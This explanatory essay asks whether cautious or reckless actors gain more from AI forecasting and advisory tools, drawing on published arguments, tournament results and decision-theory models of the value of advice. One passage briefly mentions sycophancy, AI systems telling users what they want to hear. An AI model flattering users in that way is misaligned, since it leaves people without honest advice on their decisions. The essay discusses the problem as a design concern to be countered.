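# Whether cautious or reckless actors benefit more from AI judgment and decision aids

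## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now forecast events, sift evidence and advise people on decisions. A system that does any of these is a judgment aid, because it helps its user judge what is true, likely or worth doing. Nearly anyone can use these tools, including people whose plans endanger others, so it matters whether cautious or reckless actors benefit more. Some writers expect cautious people and institutions to benefit more because they seek good advice, while reckless ones dismiss it. The AI safety researcher Chris Leong has defended this asymmetry in an essay. Others expect reckless actors to benefit more because cautious institutions adopt new tools slowly and unscrupulous ones find more uses for them.

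The answer matters for differential technology development, the idea that society should speed up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it. By that standard, society should speed up judgment aids only if the decisions they improve make other people safer on balance, which depends on who uses the aids and for what.

Even people who want to build these tools are unsure whether cautious or reckless actors would benefit more. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, thinks a great deal could depend on which tools people build, in what order, and who adopts them when. In *Design sketches* (2026), its best guess is that building forecasting and planning tools does good overall, but it calls this a judgement call and warns that the tools could strengthen "unsavoury actors" as much as society at large, or more.

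### Judgment aids and other tools

An AI forecaster takes a question about the future in ordinary words and returns a probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says these systems usually combine a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to split off part of the work. Using one is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive. In Forethought's sketch, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this into several questions precise enough to score, finds similar past cases to set a base rate, searches for newer information, and gives each question a probability. It then explains how the precise questions might differ from what the user had in mind.

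Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) uses "angels-on-the-shoulder" to mean tools that help people make decisions they would stand by. One of these is an automated briefing system that works like a chief of staff and covers a whole decision. If a hospital manager were thinking of closing a ward, the system would ask her what matters most, read her email for context, look up what happened when other hospitals closed wards, and work out who has a stake and how much power they have. It would generate options, look for their weak points, and write a short brief with a confidence level for each part. Current models handle standard situations well but do worse the more a case depends on its particular details.

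Another kind of aid is an adviser that questions the user's plan. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) proposes a design for one. (Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear.) The assistant records what the plan depends on, marks each item as assumed or established, and follows rules about when to probe, challenge, defer or escalate. It looks for problems in the user's goals, causal beliefs and procedures, such as the standard of evidence. An adviser like this can ask whether the goal is worth having, whereas a forecaster considers this only if someone asks.

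A tool that only speeds up work doesn't change what the user decides to do. Software that drafts a planning application in an hour helps the applicant whether or not the building should go up. A judgment aid might persuade the applicant to abandon the project.

People use the same chatbot for advice and for getting tasks done. According to a United Nations University summary of research on ChatGPT messages, with data up to mid-2025, 49% of messages were requests for advice or information, 40% were requests for a task to be done, and 11% expressed a thought or feeling. Among work messages, 56% were requests for a task to be done. The 49% is a loose upper bound on the use of chatbots as judgment aids, because it includes all requests for plain facts. It also combines questions about whether to sue a neighbour with questions about how to win the case.

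Access to AI is rarely the obstacle. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. (The two figures cover different periods and many of the same people, so they can't be added together.) Access to the strongest tools may be more limited. Forethought expects governments and companies to be their main users at first, because getting the most out of them takes time and a large computing budget. It worries that whoever can pay for the best foresight will use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. How far governments and companies have actually adopted AI is a question for the surveys. The gap between specialised and ordinary tools looks small for now. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general chatbots about six months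 behind specialised forecasters.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Forecasting aids are the easiest judgment aids to grade, because the outcomes eventually become known. On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

The newest result is from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the same comparison, the bots trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, so someone who picks an AI forecaster at random may get one much worse than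 the ten best.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm built around superforecasters, objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the AI systems were not compared with current human forecasts. The institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. But the Metaculus professionals were forecasting at the same time as the AI systems, and they hardly did better.

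The weak spots in AI forecasting matter more for decisions. Anyone weighing a plan wants to know what will happen *if* they go ahead. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on plain ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. AI progress is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters, human and machine, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics) within the year, which turned out far too low. A government deciding whether to let a risky AI project proceed would be asking a conditional question about AI progress, so the tournament scores probably overstate how much AI would help it.

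In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suspects that deciding what to do with a forecast is now harder than getting one. A probability gives a decision-maker little to act on without the reasons behind it and some idea of what would raise or lower it.

### Cautious and reckless actors

A cautious actor is a person or organization that gives full weight to possible harm, including harm to others, and will stop if the risk is too high. A reckless actor takes risks that a cautious one would refuse. People are reckless for different reasons, and what advice can achieve depends heavily on the reason.

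A misjudging actor underestimates the danger, like a driver who takes a flooded road because the water looks ankle-deep. If he becomes convinced that it is a metre deep, he turns round.

An indifferent actor sees the danger but cares little about harm to others. A landlord who knows that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide and lets the flat anyway is indifferent, and so are some people who seek power. A more exact estimate of the leak won't protect the tenants unless the landlord also concludes from it that he will end up in court.

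A racing actor sees the danger and cares about it, but goes ahead because a rival would anyway. A skipper who keeps fishing a collapsing stock because other boats will take whatever she leaves may know the numbers better than anybody. A private forecast is of little use to her, but a forecast might help if every crew had it and knew that the others did too. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber uses this idea to make a hopeful argument that if all governments listened to trustworthy AI advisers with shared methods of reasoning, they would recognise a common danger together and could agree to hold back. Common knowledge would not be quite enough for the skipper, who still gains by fishing while the others stay in port, so Goldhaber also wants the advisers to help design ways to check that everyone keeps the agreement. Goldhaber gives reasons for doubt as well, including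 that advisers may simply entrench what each user already believes.

Real organisations mix these. A company can underestimate one danger while it blames its competitors for another.

Caution about harm is also different from caution about new technology. A health ministry might bar its staff from using chatbots because of privacy concerns, yet recklessly approve a drug on thin evidence. An insurer might give every underwriter an AI forecaster in order to turn down dangerous business. This distinction affects how to interpret much of the later evidence. If a survey finds that public bodies adopt AI late, that is evidence that they are slow to adopt tools, but it doesn't show whether people who are cautious about serious harm are also slow to adopt them.

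### From tool to decision

A judgment aid affects the world only through someone's decisions. Uptake is the process by which the aid comes to influence those decisions, and its three steps are seeking advice, heeding it, and using it for some purpose.

A builder who wants to put houses on a flood plain may never ask for a flood forecast. Suppose he does, and it gives a one-in-four chance of a serious flood within ten years where he had assumed one in fifty. He may accept the new figure fully or barely change his estimate. If he believes the forecast, he still has to decide how to act on it. He could choose another site, raise the foundations, or keep the same plan and sell all the houses before the first bad winter.

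Selling early is an example of tactical use, which means asking a tool how to reach a fixed goal but never whether to pursue it. How much difference the tool makes depends on whether the builder seeks and heeds its advice, but what he does with the forecast determines whether the people who buy the houses benefit. Even if he sought the advice eagerly and believed all of it, selling early leaves them worse off.

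The number of people an aid influences shrinks quickly with each step between asking for advice and acting on it. If half of a group ask for advice, half of those believe it, and half of those let it affect whether they go ahead, one in eight has reconsidered the plan. An organisation may also fail to ask for reasons unrelated to attitudes to risk. Forethought notes that a tool can benefit an organisation as a whole and still not be adopted, unless adopting it also suits a person or group inside who will stake their reputation on it.

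### Three meanings of benefit

"Who benefits more?" could mean which kind of actor gains more money, safety or power. It could also mean whose decisions improve more, judged by what the actor cares about, or how each kind of actor's use of the aids affects everyone else.

These meanings of "benefit" often give different answers. Two rival traders who both buy a better forecaster may both make better decisions without getting richer, because each cancels the other's edge. The builder who sells early makes money and has decided well by his own standards, at his buyers' expense. A cautious builder who drops the site because of the same forecast may earn less that year than if she had gone ahead and been lucky, but she has kept dozens of families from being flooded. Which of the two builders benefited more depends entirely on which meaning is used.

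Forethought accepts that people can fully endorse decisions that are bad for the world. Its researchers still lean towards thinking the world is better off overall when people make better decisions by their own standards. They may be right, but this is close to assuming an answer to the question, since it holds only if the good done by better-informed cautious and misjudging actors outweighs the harm done by better-informed indifferent ones. Forethought also leaves open whether the greatest need is to improve everyone's reasoning or that of the people who already think most clearly.

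For someone deciding whether to speed up progress on these tools, the most important sense of "benefit" is the effect on everyone else, which is also the hardest to measure. Researchers can count who opens a tool, or record how far a volunteer shifts an estimate after hearing advice, but avoided harm leaves little trace, as when a flood drowns nobody because nobody had built in its path. The ideal study would offer the same tool to cautious and reckless actors, follow both from asking for advice to making a decision, and compare the harm each then did to others with the harm they would have done without the tool.

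Evidence about a single step can be useful if the assumptions about the other steps are stated. Evidence that reckless actors seldom ask for advice favours the hopeful view, provided that the few who do ask are not the ones best placed to use it to harm others. Evidence that cautious bodies adopt the aids late favours the gloomy view if "cautious" in that evidence means careful about harm and the delay lasts long enough to matter.

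## The arguments for and against an asymmetry

No one has yet offered the same tool to cautious and reckless actors and compared the harm they go on to do, so the debate rests mostly on reasoning about how each would behave. Leong (2024), in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, argues that responsible actors would gain more. Others think a neutral tool helps unscrupulous people at least as much, or that unscrupulous people are too rare to decide the matter.

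### Leong's five claims

Leong wrote the essay for a 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, which the research group AI Impacts hosted. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the judges received 90 entries and gave $4,000 to the submission that included this essay. The essay is a list of bullet points. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, remarked that bullet points often hide gaps that show up when someone writes the argument out, and writing out Leong's argument does reveal a few.

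Leong wants AI companies to stop aiming for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable ones, and to aim instead for a "wisdom explosion". In a wisdom explosion, people and AI systems would work together, perhaps across several organisations, and use the wisdom they had to gain more. Leong thinks ordinary AI capability favours reckless actors, because racing ahead brings in resources while responsible actors need time to work out how to act. Leong gives five reasons for thinking that wisdom would favour responsible actors.

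Leong argues that reckless and malicious actors are less likely to want wisdom, especially if getting it means spending less on impressive new capabilities. This claim is about who seeks advice, and a researcher could test it by measuring people's attitudes to risk, offering everyone a free adviser and counting who opens it. It sounds right for an adviser that questions its user's goals, but less so for a forecaster. Cotton-Barratt, the competition's organiser, defined wisdom in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. His example of a smart but unwise plan was a series of well-chosen steps that ends up working against its original goal, which a fraudster has as much reason to avoid as a hospital does.

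Actors with poor judgment may also seek advice, because they expect it to confirm their views. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests that people are keener to invest in a new way of finding the truth while they expect it to support what they already believe, and may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. If Finnveden is right, overconfident people will readily accept judgment aids at first, and problems will start when the aids contradict them.

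Leong also expects reckless actors to be worse at building the tools. Starting a wisdom explosion probably takes some minimum of wisdom, because the human operators are part of the system and their bad judgment would affect its output. Reckless operators who managed it anyway would need more time or a more powerful model. This disadvantage arises before uptake begins and matters only to actors who have to build their own tools, which most don't. The landlord with the leaking boiler, for example, can use the same chatbot as his tenants. Leong's point still applies to some extent to governments and companies that want their own system. One test would be to give the same model to teams with good and bad records of judgment and see whether the teams with bad records get worse forecasts.

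Wisdom may also compound. Leong thinks wiser people find it easier to become wiser still, because they can better tell good advice from bad. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* similarly argues that good reasoning tools help people recognise what would improve their reasoning further, and that bad ones make this harder. Small early differences in who uses judgment aids could therefore grow large. But the widening gap would be between good reasoners and poor ones, and an indifferent actor may reason very well. For simplicity, Leong contrasts "responsible & wise" actors with "irresponsible & unwise" ones, while granting that responsibility and wisdom don't always go together. This simplification matters because most of what Leong says about people who lack wisdom fits the misjudging actor, but hardly any of it fits an actor who is shrewd and indifferent.

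Leong doubts that a reckless actor would know what to do with a good system even if he obtained one. Leong makes an exception for more capable systems, which could help the actor work out what to ask, though he might still ignore the answer. This exception has become more important since 2024, because designers are now planning assistants that turn a vague worry into precise questions or question a plan unprompted. If such assistants work, not knowing what to ask will stop fewer people from benefiting, and the claim of an asymmetry will depend on whether reckless actors heed the advice they get, which psychologists can measure directly.

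Leong's fourth claim is that a reckless actor who did listen might reform. The technology could make him realise his foolishness, and he might then delete his model, hand it to someone more responsible, or try to become more responsible himself. This claim is about what people do with advice once they have sought and heeded it. To test it, a researcher would have to follow people who had accepted unwelcome advice and see how many dropped their plans and how many carried on more skilfully. The builder who believes the flood forecast and sells early has heeded the advice, but to reform he would have to start caring about his buyers, and a more accurate forecast gives him no reason to do that.

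Finally, responsible actors could use the tools to persuade irresponsible ones without manipulating them. Reckless actors would then not have to seek out the tools themselves. They would still have to heed the argument, so the test is whether a regulator with an AI adviser changes more minds than the same regulator without one. Irresponsible actors could also use AI to persuade responsible ones. Leong expects ordinary AI to become superhuman at persuasion soon but thinks it is not naturally well suited to honest persuasion. Finnveden wants developers to widen the gap between an AI system's ability to persuade people of truths and its ability to persuade them of anything at all. He cites one evaluation from around 2024 in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. This is mildly encouraging, though an unscrupulous persuader can still mislead people with carefully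 chosen true statements.

### What the world loses when reckless actors don't listen

Leong presents most of these claims as successive barriers. Reckless actors probably won't want the tools. If they do, they will struggle to build them or to use them well, and if they manage both, they may reform. This is a reasonable argument that the tools are fairly safe, because each barrier stops some of the people who got past the one before.

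The argument has a problem as a claim about who benefits. If listening to a judgment aid would make reckless actors cautious, then getting them to listen may be the most valuable thing the aid could do. Any reason to think they won't listen is therefore also a reason to expect the world to miss what may be the largest gain from these aids.

A cautious actor has usually avoided the worst mistakes already, so advice has less left to correct than it does for a reckless one, and a formal model can quantify the difference. Two people who each run a dam illustrate this. One inspects hers every month, and an AI adviser helps her find a few cracks sooner. The other hasn't inspected his in years because he is sure it is sound. If he asked the same adviser and believed it, he might save the town below. Leong may well be right that he won't ask, but then the town would go without that protection.

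These points don't make Leong's claims inconsistent, but they do mean that reckless actors' tendency to ignore advice can be good or bad, depending on why they are reckless. Other people are safer when an actor who is indifferent to harm refuses a tool that would have helped him hurt people more efficiently, but they are in more danger when an actor who has misjudged the risk refuses a tool that would have stopped him. Researchers who found that risk-takers consult AI less often could not tell which of these was happening unless they also knew what the risk-takers believed and cared about.

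The reckless actors who do ask for advice won't be typical either, because people who choose to use a tool already differ from those who don't (a selection effect). A reckless actor may consult an adviser because he has begun to doubt his plan, or because he has no doubts and wants help carrying it out. Leong's hope of reform is realistic for those with doubts. If most reckless users have none, the barriers will have kept out the people whom advice could have changed.

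### Do more options mean more to gain?

Dawn Drescher's post *How might better collective decision-making backfire?* (Effective Altruism Forum, 13 December 2020) sets out the opposing argument. Drescher had started a project to help groups build shared models of uncertain questions, and wanted to know what harm it might do if it worked.

Drescher worries that unscrupulous people may benefit more from a tool for making better decisions because they have fewer moral constraints. Such a tool is probably neutral about values. Drescher argues that the ethical, legal and cooperative ways of reaching a goal are only some of the possible ways, which also include fraud and force, so the best method overall is at least as good as the best ethical, legal and cooperative one.

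The set reasoning is nearly right. It leaves out how other people react. A trader who is known to cheat loses partners who would have dealt with an honest one, so being willing to do anything can shrink the list of things one is able to do. Set that aside, though, and the conclusion still doesn't follow. The unscrupulous actor does at least as well as the scrupulous one with the tool, but he also did at least as well without it. What matters here is the value of advice: how much better an actor expects to do with the advice than without it, measured by what that actor cares about. Write *V*(*B*, advice) for the best result the unscrupulous actor can expect with advice and *V*(*B*, none) for the best without it, and likewise for *A*. From the fact that *B* contains *A*, we get

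*V*(*B*, advice) ≥ *V*(*A*, advice) and *V*(*B*, none) ≥ *V*(*A*, none).

Nothing follows about which of the two gains is larger, *V*(*B*, advice) − *V*(*B*, none) or *V*(*A*, advice) − *V*(*A*, none).

Suppose a strike will close one of two ports, with an even chance of either. A cargo sent to the open port earns $100,000, and one sent to the closed port earns nothing. An honest importer has to guess, so he expects $50,000, and a perfect forecast of the strike raises that to $100,000. A dishonest importer can also bribe officials to unload her ship wherever it arrives, which leaves her $90,000 after the bribe. With the forecast, she no longer needs to bribe anyone and earns $100,000. She never does worse than he does, as Drescher's argument implies, but the forecast is worth five times as much to him.

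A different extra option reverses the result. Suppose both ports are open and lawful trade earns $50,000 either way. The dishonest importer can smuggle instead, making $200,000 if customs officers leave her ship alone and losing $200,000 if they search it, again with even chances. Without a forecast, smuggling earns nothing on average, so she prudently trades lawfully. A perfect forecast of searches leads her to smuggle whenever the officers will leave her ship alone and trade lawfully when they won't, which raises her average to $125,000. Better information therefore causes a crime that her prudence would otherwise have prevented, while the honest importer gains nothing from the same forecast.

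An extra option makes advice more valuable if the option's success depends on something an adviser can reveal, but less valuable if the option is safe whatever the adviser would say. Unscrupulous methods include both kinds of option. People planning a fraud or coup have to guess who will notice and who will resist, so a good forecast would probably be very valuable to them. A ruler who can jail his opponents has less need to know what would win them over.

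Scruples also create a need for advice. A landlord who would fix a dangerous boiler can use a better estimate of the leak, but an indifferent landlord has almost no use for one. Forecasts of harm to other people are therefore more useful to cautious actors, while forecasts of getting caught or meeting resistance may be more useful to indifferent ones. A general chatbot supplies both kinds, so which group gains more depends partly on which questions it answers well and whether it refuses any.

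Drescher also lists reasons for hope. Unscrupulous people often have goals that the police will stop them from reaching, however well they plan. A tool that works better with more collaborators is less useful to conspirators, because each recruit might blow the whistle. A narcissistic leader may refuse to adopt a collaborative decision system because he sees it as a threat to his authority. But Drescher adds that such a leader might like a system that kept members from testing their own opinions, since it would help him silence dissenters.

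The last two of these protections work better for the collaborative software Drescher had in mind than for an AI adviser. A leader can consult a chatbot alone, with no colleague to report him or watch him change his mind. His vanity may still keep him from heeding unwelcome advice, but if the chatbot is sycophantic, he may never hear any. The police also offer little protection against a government that commands them.

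DonyChristie, another contributor to the discussion, pointed out that a group that reasons better could act more effectively against people it hates, and that people commit some of their worst violence while convinced they are doing good. In reply, Drescher quoted an argument from the paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. When rivals all get better at coercing each other, their gains tend to cancel, much as two chess players who both train hard stay about evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperation add up. This is a reason to expect good effects from judgment aids even if cautious and reckless actors benefit equally. But it holds only when both sides have the tools, not when someone faces a better-equipped bully.

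### Misunderstanding, malice and indifference

Another hopeful argument is that few people mean harm. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (September 2025), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guessed that genuinely malicious actors are "just not that common". It argues that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences, or miss a solution that would have been better for everyone. It thinks this is usually true even when companies pollute rivers or governments start unnecessary wars. If so, widely available judgment aids should prevent more bad outcomes than they cause. The organisation describes the premise as an assumption that seems reasonable, but offers no count of harmful decisions to support it.

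The river example doesn't fit neatly into a choice between misunderstanding and malice. The owner of a factory that discharges solvent often knows where it goes and bears nobody ill will. He saves money and is indifferent to the harm done to people downstream. Such indifference is surely far more common than malice. An AI negotiator might help the residents reach a deal with him, but only if they can offer him something or make trouble for him.

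Wars are better evidence for the premise, though a forecast might not be enough to prevent one. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often fight when a settlement would leave everyone better off because they have trouble sharing information or making commitments that others can rely on. Better intelligence may help with the first problem. The racing actor has the second problem too, and the remedy is a way to check that the other side is keeping its promise. 80,000 Hours hopes that AI systems can also help here by monitoring agreements impartially, which is a different job from forecasting or advising.

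Even if most harmful decisions are honest errors, those errors may not cause most of the harm, because a thousand of them may do less damage than one successful coup. 80,000 Hours admits that groups with better forecasting or negotiation tools could use them to gain an illegitimate advantage and, in extreme cases, to seize power. It therefore wants the tools to be used widely and in key institutions, so that no single group has exclusive access to the best advice, and it expects this to take dedicated effort. The proposal is sensible, but by making it 80,000 Hours concedes that the rarity of malice isn't enough protection.

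Finnveden makes a similar claim about a narrower set of dangers. He thinks most of the risk of AI takeover and of human extinction comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people want neither. He writes that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's estimate, but the reasoning is strong. A takeover would also harm the people who caused it, so even a thoroughly selfish person has reason to heed a warning.

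This suggests dividing the cases by whether decision-makers share in the harm, rather than by how common malice is. When they do share in it, good advice can restrain indifferent actors as well as those who misjudge the risk, and the hopeful premise looks right. But when they profit while others suffer, as the polluter does and the leader of a coup expects to, advice restrains only those who care about the people harmed. Racing actors complicate the first group because they may go ahead even at great risk to themselves.

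### Whose reasoning has to improve

Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend on raising the floor, meaning everyone's reasoning, or the ceiling, meaning that of the clearest thinkers.

Some problems can be solved by the people who reason best. If a small team finds a vaccine, people who reason badly can still benefit from it. For these problems, Leong's picture is good news, because it hardly matters that reckless actors ignore judgment aids, provided that the clearest thinkers use them and others copy the results. Other problems depend on the least careful actors. One careless laboratory can release a virus, however wise the others are. Leong's own case against an intelligence explosion describes a world of this second kind, in which dangerous capabilities spread and attackers need to be lucky only once while defenders need to be lucky every time. In that world, it is not very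 reassuring that reckless actors will go without good advice.

Uneven uptake of AI advice could even make matters worse. Goldhaber (2026), in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, warns that some groups may listen to cautious AI models while others race forward, which would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each hunter does best by joining the hunt as long as the others join too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If every AI company believed that racing might destroy it, each would be glad to stop once it was confident that the others would. A company that doesn't believe this races whatever the others do. Only that company is in a prisoner's dilemma, but its racing makes stopping unsafe for the rest. Goldhaber would like shared institutions, such as structured debate, to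 bring the groups' conclusions together.

A simple formula helps to show how much depends on who adopts the tools. Lizka V (2021), in *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"*, a piece for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats the benefit an institution brings to the world roughly as a product:

benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors.

Value-alignment means how closely an institution's aims match the public good, and it can be negative. Another factor is how much power the institution has. If a company wants only to open giant factory farms, better decisions by its managers will do no good or cause harm. A tool that improves decisions everywhere therefore helps on balance only if it increases the good done by well-meaning institutions more than the harm done by the rest. Lizka V thinks it plausibly does, but wants people who build general-purpose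 tools to argue for this explicitly.

Differential adoption, where some kinds of institution adopt a tool sooner or more fully than others, can change who benefits more even if nobody's aims change. Suppose nine in ten institutions mean well but take years to approve new software, while the tenth has bad aims and starts using it within a week. During those years the tool does harm on balance, and some of that harm may be irreversible. Governments' slowness to adopt AI would therefore matter whatever their attitude to risk. Finnveden thinks that if the tools become powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can keep a check on the others.

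The formula treats an institution's aims as fixed while its decisions improve, so it leaves out a possibility Leong cares about, that an adviser could lead managers to question those aims. That would change the first term as well as the second. The institutions with the worst aims are the least likely to seek such an adviser, but they may still have to listen to a regulator, a court or a business partner who has used one. Where safety depends on how the worst actors behave, Leong's claim about persuasion therefore matters more than the other four, because it is the only one that offers a way to reach reckless actors who never seek advice.

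## What models of advice predict

Economists and decision theorists use simple models to calculate how much each kind of actor should expect to gain from advice. These models leave out much of what makes real people hard to advise. In the example below, reckless actors have little reason to want a forecast, as Leong claims, but the only actor who does want one becomes slightly more dangerous by using it.

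### Why free advice shouldn't hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that a rational person who can get free evidence before making a decision should never expect to do worse by looking at it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

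Suppose an actor has to choose one of several acts and isn't sure what the world is like. Without advice, it picks the act with the highest expected payoff. With advice, it waits for the answer, revises its probabilities, and picks the act that is best in the light of that answer. The value of advice is the difference between the two:

value of advice = Σₑ *P*(*e*) × maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *e*] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*)]

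Here *e* is a possible answer, *a* is a possible act, and *u*(*a*) is the actor's payoff from that act. The term before the minus sign is the average of the best expected payoffs after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The term after it is the best expected payoff without an answer.

The difference can't be negative, because the actor could always decide in advance to ignore the answer and act as it would have without it. That plan earns exactly as much as having no advice, and the actor is free to choose a better one. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the two halves of the formula differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. Choosing separately after each answer is at least as good as choosing once for all of them.

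The difference is zero if the same act is best whatever the answer. This matters more than the guarantee for comparing cautious and reckless actors. Someone who would go ahead after any possible forecast gains nothing from hearing one, even if it is free and very accurate.

The guarantee also depends on several conditions that Skyrms spells out. One is that asking must not change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and strikes it to check. Companies can have a similar problem. If a landlord commissions a report on a leaking boiler, a court may read it later, so asking carries a risk for a landlord who plans to let the flat anyway. The actor must also expect to use the answer sensibly, unlike the "compulsive loser" Skyrms imagines, who learns the truth and then picks the worst act available.

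The guarantee does not hold in every decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, where people judge an act partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that it also fails for people whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities, at least under the existing theories of how such people should choose. Many people facing a new technology may have such vague beliefs. Good's proof also covers only someone acting alone. If rivals know that an actor has looked at the evidence, they may respond in ways that leave the actor worse off.

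Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the outcome the actor expects, judged by its own beliefs and aims, and not the outcome for anyone else.

A related theorem identifies when one adviser is at least as useful as another to every rational actor, in every decision. Blackwell (1951) proved it in *Comparison of Experiments* for cases where the world can be in one of two states, and extended it in 1953. In the plainer statement by Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, the condition holds exactly when the second adviser's answers could be produced by adding noise to the first's. If a developer improves a forecaster in this sense, neither cautious nor reckless actors should expect to lose by the change. But the theorem doesn't determine how much each group gains, so it doesn't show who benefits more. Many pairs of advisers also can't be ranked this way, because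 people differ in which of the two is more useful to them.

### One well and four managers

A numerical example shows how much the reason for recklessness matters. Suppose a company can drill a well through the rock around a town's aquifer. If the rock is sound, the well earns $10 million. If the rock is cracked, the well poisons the aquifer and the loss is $60 million. There is a 20% chance that the rock is cracked. An AI forecaster studies the survey data and gives either an all-clear or a warning, and it is right 80% of the time whether the rock is sound or cracked.

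A cautious manager counts the whole loss, including the part that falls on the townspeople. Without advice, she expects a payoff of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = −4 from drilling, so she doesn't drill and earns nothing. With the forecaster, she drills only after an all-clear. The chance that the rock is sound and she gets an all-clear is 64%, and the chance that it is cracked and she gets one by mistake is 4%. Her expected payoff is therefore (0.64 × 10) − (0.04 × 60) = 4, so the advice is worth 4 to her.

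An indifferent manager counts the loss as only 5, because he would pay a fine and the town would bear the rest. Before any advice, he expects to make 7 from drilling. A warning raises the chance of cracked rock to 50%, but he still expects to make 2.5, so he drills anyway and the forecaster is worth nothing to him.

A manager who misjudges the risk cares about the town as much as the cautious one does, but she believes the chance of cracked rock is 2%. A warning raises her estimate to about 7.5%. With 10 to win and 60 to lose, drilling seems worthwhile at any risk below about 14%. She too drills whatever the forecaster reports, so she expects its advice to be worth nothing. At the true odds, she loses 4 on average, but she would make 4 if she stopped at every warning. Following the forecaster's advice would therefore gain her 8, twice what it gains the cautious manager.

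The misjudging actor revises her estimate exactly as much as probability theory requires, given where she started. By her own figures, obeying the warnings would leave her worse off by 1 on average. An actor who misjudges can therefore reason correctly about each new piece of evidence and still ignore good advice.

A manager in a race knows that a rival will drill into the same rock whatever she does. If the rock is cracked, the rival's well will poison the aquifer, and a second well will add nothing to the damage. Staying out would protect nobody and give up her chance of earning 10. She therefore drills regardless of the forecast, which is worth nothing to her unless it could also help to stop the rival.

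| Manager | Without the forecaster | With the forecaster | Gain, by the true odds | Chance of a poisoned aquifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Doesn't drill | Drills after an all-clear | 4 | 0% → 4% |
| Misjudging, heeds warnings | Drills | Drills after an all-clear | 8 | 20% → 4% |
| Misjudging, ignores warnings | Drills | Drills | 0 | 20% → 20% |
| Indifferent | Drills | Drills | 0 | 20% → 20% |
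| Racing | Drills | Drills | 0 | 20% → 20% |

Only the cautious manager expects to gain anything from the forecaster, so if using it takes even a little money or effort, only she will use it. This supports Leong's claim that reckless actors are less likely to want wisdom. But her use of the forecaster puts the town in slightly more danger, because she used to leave the rock alone and now drills about two times in three.

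She has weighed the town's losses in full against the value of the well, so she isn't behaving badly. But if the company's owners keep the earnings and the town bears the damage, her use of the forecaster brings the town an average loss of 2.4 (4% of 60) and no benefit.

Whether advice increases her risk depends on what she would have done without it. If the loss were 30 instead of 60, she would have drilled even without advice, and the forecaster would have cut the risk to the aquifer from 20% to 4%. Good forecasts make cautious people more willing to take on projects they would have refused, but also reduce the risk from projects they would have approved anyway. Which effect is larger depends on how many projects of each kind there are, which can't be determined from the models.

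If all managers were like those in the table, each cautious user would add 4 percentage points of risk, and each misjudging manager who started to heed warnings would remove 16. The forecaster would then reduce the total number of disasters only if more than one misjudging manager started to heed warnings for every four cautious users. That ratio comes from numbers chosen for the example, but it shows that the total can depend heavily on reaching a few people who are wrong about the danger.

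### What would get through to the reckless

The misjudging manager would heed the forecaster if her own starting estimate were a bit less wrong. The forecast can change the decision of anyone who puts the chance of cracked rock between 4% and 40%. People with lower estimates would drill despite a warning, and people with higher estimates would hold off despite an all-clear. An adviser who persuaded her that one in five wells like this one fails would therefore do more good than one who only issued warnings. AI forecasters that look up similar past cases and explain their reasoning have some chance of correcting her estimate, if she believes them.

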